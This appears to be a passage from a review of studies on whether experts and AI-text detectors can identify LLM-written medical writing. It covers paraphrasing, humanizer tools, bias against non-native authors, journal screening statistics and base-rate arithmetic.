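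**Newer models.** Some expert readers struggled to spot AI text even from early chatbots. The orthopaedic surgeons failed on ChatGPT text from 2023. *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard* reported that eight experienced spine specialists averaged only 53.8% on abstracts by ChatGPT and Google's early chatbot Bard. The urology study gives direct evidence that the choice of model matters, because the same readers judged different models' accounts of the same papers. But it compared models available in the same week, so it can't show whether newer models are harder to spot.

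The gap in quality between the human and AI text may matter more for detection than the model's date. In the basic-research test, the gap was 4.3 points for abstracts without subheadings, 3.4 for those with three and 2.3 for those with four, and the experts' accuracy fell in the same order. The urologists rated Claude's abstracts almost the same as the human ones and could not tell them apart, while they rated GPT-5.5's abstracts lowest and identified them most often. These results are suggestive but not conclusive, because readers may give lower ratings to text they suspect is AI-generated, and the three formats came from three different journals. If this explanation is right, the professors' habit of treating faults as signs of AI worked because the text from GPT-3.5 and Wordtune contained those faults. With fluent text from a newer model, the same habit would mostly lead readers to suspect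 human authors.

**Abstracts against full articles.** In *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, Abani, Volk and colleagues (2023) directly measured whether more text helps readers detect AI writing. Thirteen specialists read three pairs of abstracts and tried to identify the one in each pair written by ChatGPT, with "unsure" as an allowed answer. The proportions who succeeded were 31%, 54% and 31% for the three pairs, and the highest was for the topic they knew best. After the specialists read the matching introductions and reference lists, the figures rose to 69%, 77% and 69%.

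The longer text also contained references that ChatGPT had made up on request, and some reviewers relied on them. One remarked on the "generic references" to authors such as Davis, Johnson and Smith. The improvement may therefore have come more from having references to check than from the extra length. Later results are consistent with this, since 500 words of introduction did not help the simulation researchers, and a complete manuscript did not help most of the reviewers in the study by Öztürk and colleagues. The genuine methods and results may likewise have helped the professors in the 2024 study, but nobody tested the professors without that material.

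**Errors from rewording.** The idea that Wordtune's errors in word choice gave the 2024 articles away remains conjecture. In the nearest test, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the five most skilled readers caught an average of 92.7% of plain GPT-4o articles and 94.7% of paraphrased ones, so paraphrasing made almost no difference. But the paraphrases came from a prompted LLM, which would be less likely than Wordtune to leave clumsy near-synonyms.

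Warning readers to look for AI can't be enough by itself, since the orthopaedic surgeons knew that some of their abstracts were AI-written and the reviewers of the cardiac-arrest paper knew that it might be. A warning may still help, but none of these studies compared warned readers with unwarned ones, so the size of any effect is unknown. The closest thing to ordinary reviewing is a cardiology congress where, according to *Confidence without consensus*, AI-generated and human-written submissions received statistically indistinguishable blinded ratings. Those ratings don't show whether anyone recognised the AI-generated submissions.

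**Experience with LLMs** is the explanation with the best evidence, most of it from outside medicine. Russell and colleagues paid freelancers to judge general non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them AI-written. Four people who never used LLMs, or never used them for writing, caught 56.7% of the GPT-4o articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five who often used LLMs for writing caught 92.7% of the GPT-4o articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. The less experienced group treated fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than machines. The experienced readers knew which particular words LLMs overuse and that people make more grammatical errors.

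The majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong on one of 300 articles over five rounds, which included another company's model, a newer OpenAI model called o1-pro, and attempts to disguise AI text. Individual readers were less reliable. For example, one caught 87% of the plain GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro. The groups were tiny, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about scientific papers.

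The evidence that experience with LLMs helps readers is weaker for medical writing. Board members with LLM experience did better in the *Stroke* contest, but in the test by Doru and colleagues their advantage was only 74% to 67%, a difference well within chance. Technical knowledge of LLMs may not be the kind of experience that helps, since readers with machine-learning expertise also struggled to identify LLM-written abstracts in *LLM or Human?* (2026).

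None of these comparisons assigned readers at random, so frequent users might differ from other readers in other ways, such as having an ear for style. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) avoids this problem by randomly assigning 254 Czech speakers to two groups. Everyone saw pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. One group learned after each pair whether it had chosen correctly, while the other had to wait until the end. The group with immediate feedback became significantly more accurate and better at judging its own accuracy. The other group made most of its errors when it felt most confident. Training was less effective in earlier work cited by Dibia (2026) in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, where it raised readers' accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55%.

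## Later tests of detectors and their use by medical journals

In tests since 2023, the better detectors have caught most text that an LLM wrote from scratch. They have done much worse on human writing that an LLM has reworded and on the output of humanizers, which are tools sold to reword AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Meanwhile, medical publishers have begun running detectors on thousands of papers.

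### Human text reworded by an LLM

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, distinguished text that an LLM wrote from human text that an LLM reworded, which most tests combine. They started with 1,800 English texts written by people, a mix of news, stories and web pages of 150 to 500 words. Four small models that anyone can download each produced three versions of every text: one written from the topic alone, a rewording of that version, and a rewording of the human original. They then set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts, and measured its sensitivity.

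| Detector | LLM text | LLM text reworded by the same LLM | Human text reworded by an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Fast-DetectGPT, like Binoculars, works from word probabilities, while RADAR is a classifier trained to withstand paraphrase. Two older classifiers caught less than 3% of each kind of text. Fast-DetectGPT still had an AUROC of 0.87 on reworded human text, but at a cut-off strict enough to protect honest authors it missed more than two-thirds of these texts, so judging by AUROC alone would have hidden much of the problem.

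A likely reason is that an LLM rewording a person's text has to keep facts, names and an order of ideas that it would not have chosen itself, so the result is less predictable than what it writes freely. Perrone and Romano do not attribute the whole gap to who wrote the first draft, because the models also changed the human texts more heavily than they changed their own.

Human text that an LLM has reworded is also hard to classify fairly. The findings and argument are the author's, but much of the wording is the machine's, so neither "human" nor "AI" fully describes it. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) reports a broad consensus that authors may use an LLM to make their writing more readable. A detector may therefore correctly flag AI wording in a paper that breaks none of the journal's rules.

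The 2024 study did not include this case. Its AI-rephrased articles were ChatGPT's prose reworded by another AI tool, which is closer to the middle column of the table, where detectors' performance drops little. So Originality.ai's 100% result does not show how it would classify a physiotherapist's own draft after an LLM had polished it. *ARB* doesn't show this either, because it covers no medical papers or commercial detectors.

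Its models were also small and old by 2026 standards, but text from newer models seems even harder to identify for detectors that rely on word probabilities. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had LLMs rewrite 92 passages from US federal agencies in a machine-like style. On the passages rewritten by 2026 models, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs below 0.4, so they usually rated the human original as more machine-like than the rewrite. Jev, a general-purpose AI model that was asked who had produced each text, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the full set of rewrites, but at a cut-off of 50% it also labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

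### Humanizers

Originality.ai succeeded with Wordtune but not with humanizers, even in 2023. That year, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare had GPT-4 paraphrase 20 abstracts from the journal *Eye*, as Science Times' *Researchers Say Undetectable AI May Be a 'Modern Threat to Academia'* (2023) describes. Originality.ai gave the paraphrases an average score of 91.3%, which fell to 27.8% after a humanizer reworded them.

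These are average scores, so 27.8% is not the share of abstracts the detector caught. They should be compared with its average of about 99 on the Wordtune articles in the 2024 study, which is still very much higher. Wordtune is designed to improve prose, not to get past detectors as humanizers are, so a test with Wordtune is a poor guide to how a detector will handle humanized text. The texts also differed, since the *Eye* abstracts were short and began as human writing, while the Wordtune articles were long and began as ChatGPT output.

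The same thing happened to GPTZero in a test on dental research. In *Humanization of AI-generated abstracts in oral radiology*, Alencar-Palha, Ocampo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini the methods and results of 30 papers from before ChatGPT's release. Each chatbot wrote an abstract for every paper. Both chatbots and two humanizers then reworded all 60 abstracts. The table shows GPTZero's average scores.

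| Version of the abstract | Written by ChatGPT | Written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Not reworded | 85.7% | 71.1% |
| Reworded by ChatGPT | 86.9% | 94.8% |
| Reworded by Gemini | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| First humanizer | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| Second humanizer | 2.8% | 3.1% |

The human originals averaged 10.6%, which was not significantly different from any of the humanized groups. Asking a chatbot to make the text sound human did not lower the scores, and it raised them for Gemini's abstracts.

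Alencar-Palha and colleagues set no cut-off, so they report no sensitivity. However, the scores after the second humanizer varied so little around their averages that none of those 60 abstracts can have scored above 17%. Any cut-off above 17% would have missed them all, and a lower one would have wrongly flagged some of the human originals, which scored 20% or more.

Detector companies have responded by training on humanized text. *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper from the detector company Pangram, reports a detector that stays fairly accurate even on humanizers that were not used in its training. *Detecting AI Humanized Text*, from its competitor GPTZero, reports that GPTZero's detector caught 93.5% of texts from more than a dozen paraphrasing tools, while Pangram's caught 50.2% and a light version of Originality.ai's caught 57.3%. Each company's detector did well in that company's own test, and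 sensitivity means little without the false positive rate. Independent tests of the current versions on medical papers would be more informative than either company's test.

Humanizers can also alter details in a text, which matters more in medicine than in most fields. Wang and colleagues compared the output of 11 commercial humanizers with the source texts, which were mainly essays, blog posts, business writing and news. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35 to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, but ten of the 11 tools changed or dropped a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents. In a clinical paper, an altered number could be a dose. A referee who checked the figures in the discussion against the results might catch the error without considering whether AI wrote the text.

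### Newer models and non-native authors

Pratama's study, published in *PeerJ Computer Science*, tested three free detectors on abstracts from 72 articles in computing, social science and education, all dating from 2021 or earlier. Half the articles had authors at institutions in English-speaking countries, and the other half had authors at institutions where English is not widely spoken. ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro each wrote a new abstract from every title and, in a separate session, polished every original for clarity.

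| Detector | Human abstracts not cleared as human | AI abstracts missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0% | 2.8% |
| ZeroGPT | 16.7% | 45.1% |
| DetectGPT | 31.9% | 52.1% |

This nearly reverses the ranking from 2023, when ZeroGPT did very well and GPTZero did badly. The cause is unclear because both the detectors and the language models had changed since then, and Pratama used abstracts while Liu and colleagues used long sections of articles. A journal can't rely on a two-year-old test to choose a detector.

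Liu and colleagues recommended a cut-off of 42.45% for ZeroGPT, but *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard* found that 52.5% worked best for spine surgery abstracts. Even at that cut-off, the sensitivity was only 73.7% and the specificity 85%.

Pratama's results for polished abstracts suggest that detectors may be unfair to authors outside English-speaking countries. GPTZero, the most accurate of the three, gave polished abstracts an average score of 31% when their authors were in English-speaking countries and 45% when they were not. It labelled 11% and 25% of these abstracts, respectively, as wholly AI, although a person had written every original. The bias appeared only after polishing, as GPTZero had flagged none of the originals from either group. Perhaps the LLMs changed more in the abstracts by non-native writers, who would then be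 flagged more often because they needed more help.

The difference in average scores is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the test treated the two polished versions of each abstract as independent. They share an author and a subject, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be if they were independent. The other two detectors showed no significant difference in scores. The choice of LLM mattered more than the author's country. GPTZero's average score was 56% for abstracts polished by Gemini and 20% for those polished by ChatGPT.

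### Detectors on published papers

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest application of Originality.ai to medical papers, covering 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged an article when it classified more than 10% of the text as probably AI-generated. It flagged 195 articles (2.7%) overall, but the monthly share rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. Before LLMs were in wide use, it flagged between 0 and 2.2% of articles each month, and most of those flags were presumably false.

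Only 15 articles disclosed that an LLM had helped with the writing, and the detector flagged six of them. It did not necessarily miss the other nine, because an author who used ChatGPT to fix a few sentences would disclose it, but the article would still fall below the 10% threshold.

Such a count is better evidence about the trend than about any one author. If p is the true share of AI-written articles, s the detector's sensitivity and e its false positive rate, the share it flags is

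$$f = s\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

The detector flagged 11.3% of articles in March 2025. If it caught every AI-written article and its false positive rate was 2.2%, the highest monthly rate before LLMs, then about 9% of articles were AI-written. If it had no false positives and caught only 40% of AI-written articles, its rate among the 15 articles that disclosed AI use, then 28% were. The level is therefore uncertain, but it has risen well above zero under either set of assumptions. This conclusion depends on a steady false positive rate, which may have risen if human authors have begun to pick up LLM phrasing.

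An editor with one flagged article from that month is in a worse position because, on the first assumption, about 18% of the flags would be false, and the score doesn't show which ones. Wolfrath and colleagues say that their results can't definitively identify the articles whose authors used AI.

Authors declare AI use more often when a journal asks them directly. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted declarations in 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of the manuscripts overall, and the share rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. For *JAMA Network Open* the share was 4.1%, compared with 0.2% in the acknowledgments that Wolfrath and colleagues searched. These figures are not directly comparable, because the declarations also cover uses such as data analysis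 and the search included acknowledgments from before ChatGPT existed. Half of the declared uses were for language and editing, and only 8% were for drafting content.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) screened submissions with Pangram's detector. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), citing *Nature*, reports that the detector found probable LLM text in 23% of the abstracts and 5% of the peer reviews submitted in 2024. Evanko, who works for the AACR, concluded that the detector had "virtually no false positives". Flagged manuscripts were less likely to be sent out for review. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) interprets this as a sign of bias against AI use, but it could equally mean that weaker manuscripts contain more AI text.

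Estimates rise much further when they include any LLM editing. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) reports that Holzwarth and colleagues used shifts in word frequency to infer LLM use, and found signs of it in 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025. Their method cannot distinguish minor corrections from a discussion section written by an LLM. The share of "AI" papers in medicine may therefore range from about a tenth to nearly all, depending on the date and on how a journal defines the term.

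### Screening manuscripts

Liu and colleagues propose that journals use a detector alongside ordinary peer review by at least two referees. If the detector and the referees all label a manuscript as AI-generated, the authors may appeal, and the editor-in-chief and one member of the editorial board make the final decision.

How well this would work depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among all those a journal checks. In the study, it was 50%. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 100 are AI-written. A professor with the study's average sensitivity of 98% would catch 98 of them but, with a false positive rate of 12%, would also wrongly flag 108 of the other 900. More than half of the accused authors would be innocent. The table applies the same arithmetic to other rules.

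| Rule | AI-written manuscripts in 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One professor | 100 | 98 | 108 | 48% |
| Both professors agree | 100 | 96 | 54 | 64% |
| ZeroGPT, cut-off 42.45% | 100 | 98 | 72 | 58% |
| One professor | 500 | 490 | 60 | 89% |

The reader is equally skilled in the first and last rows, but the chance that an accusation is right rises from 48% to 89% only because the base rate differs.

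Requiring both professors to agree halves the false alarms, from 12% of human-written articles to 6% (three of the 50 originals in the study). The reduction wasn't larger because certain articles misled them both. If their errors had been independent, both would have flagged only 1.4% of human-written articles (12% of 12%), or 13 in 900.

Adding a detector looks more promising. Originality.ai and ZeroGPT classified all three of those originals as human-written, so the full procedure would have produced no false accusations in the study. But the study included only 50 originals, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 7%, or about 64 false alarms among 900 human-written manuscripts, though it is probably much lower.

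All these figures also depend on referees being as good as the two professors. A referee who performed like the eight urologists who read abstracts by 2026 models would correctly flag 49 of the same 1,000 manuscripts and wrongly flag 338. Only 13% of the flags would be correct, barely more than if the referee had picked manuscripts at random.

The right of appeal is meant to catch remaining errors, but Liu and colleagues do not say what evidence an appeal would need to succeed. If the editor-in-chief and the board member only reread the manuscript, the same features that misled the referees may mislead them too. Drafts and a file's version history would give them new evidence. They would also need a clear rule about which uses of AI are allowed, and journals are still revising their rules. PLOS Medicine (2026), for example, published an editorial on 2 December about its updated policies on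 AI use and disclosure.
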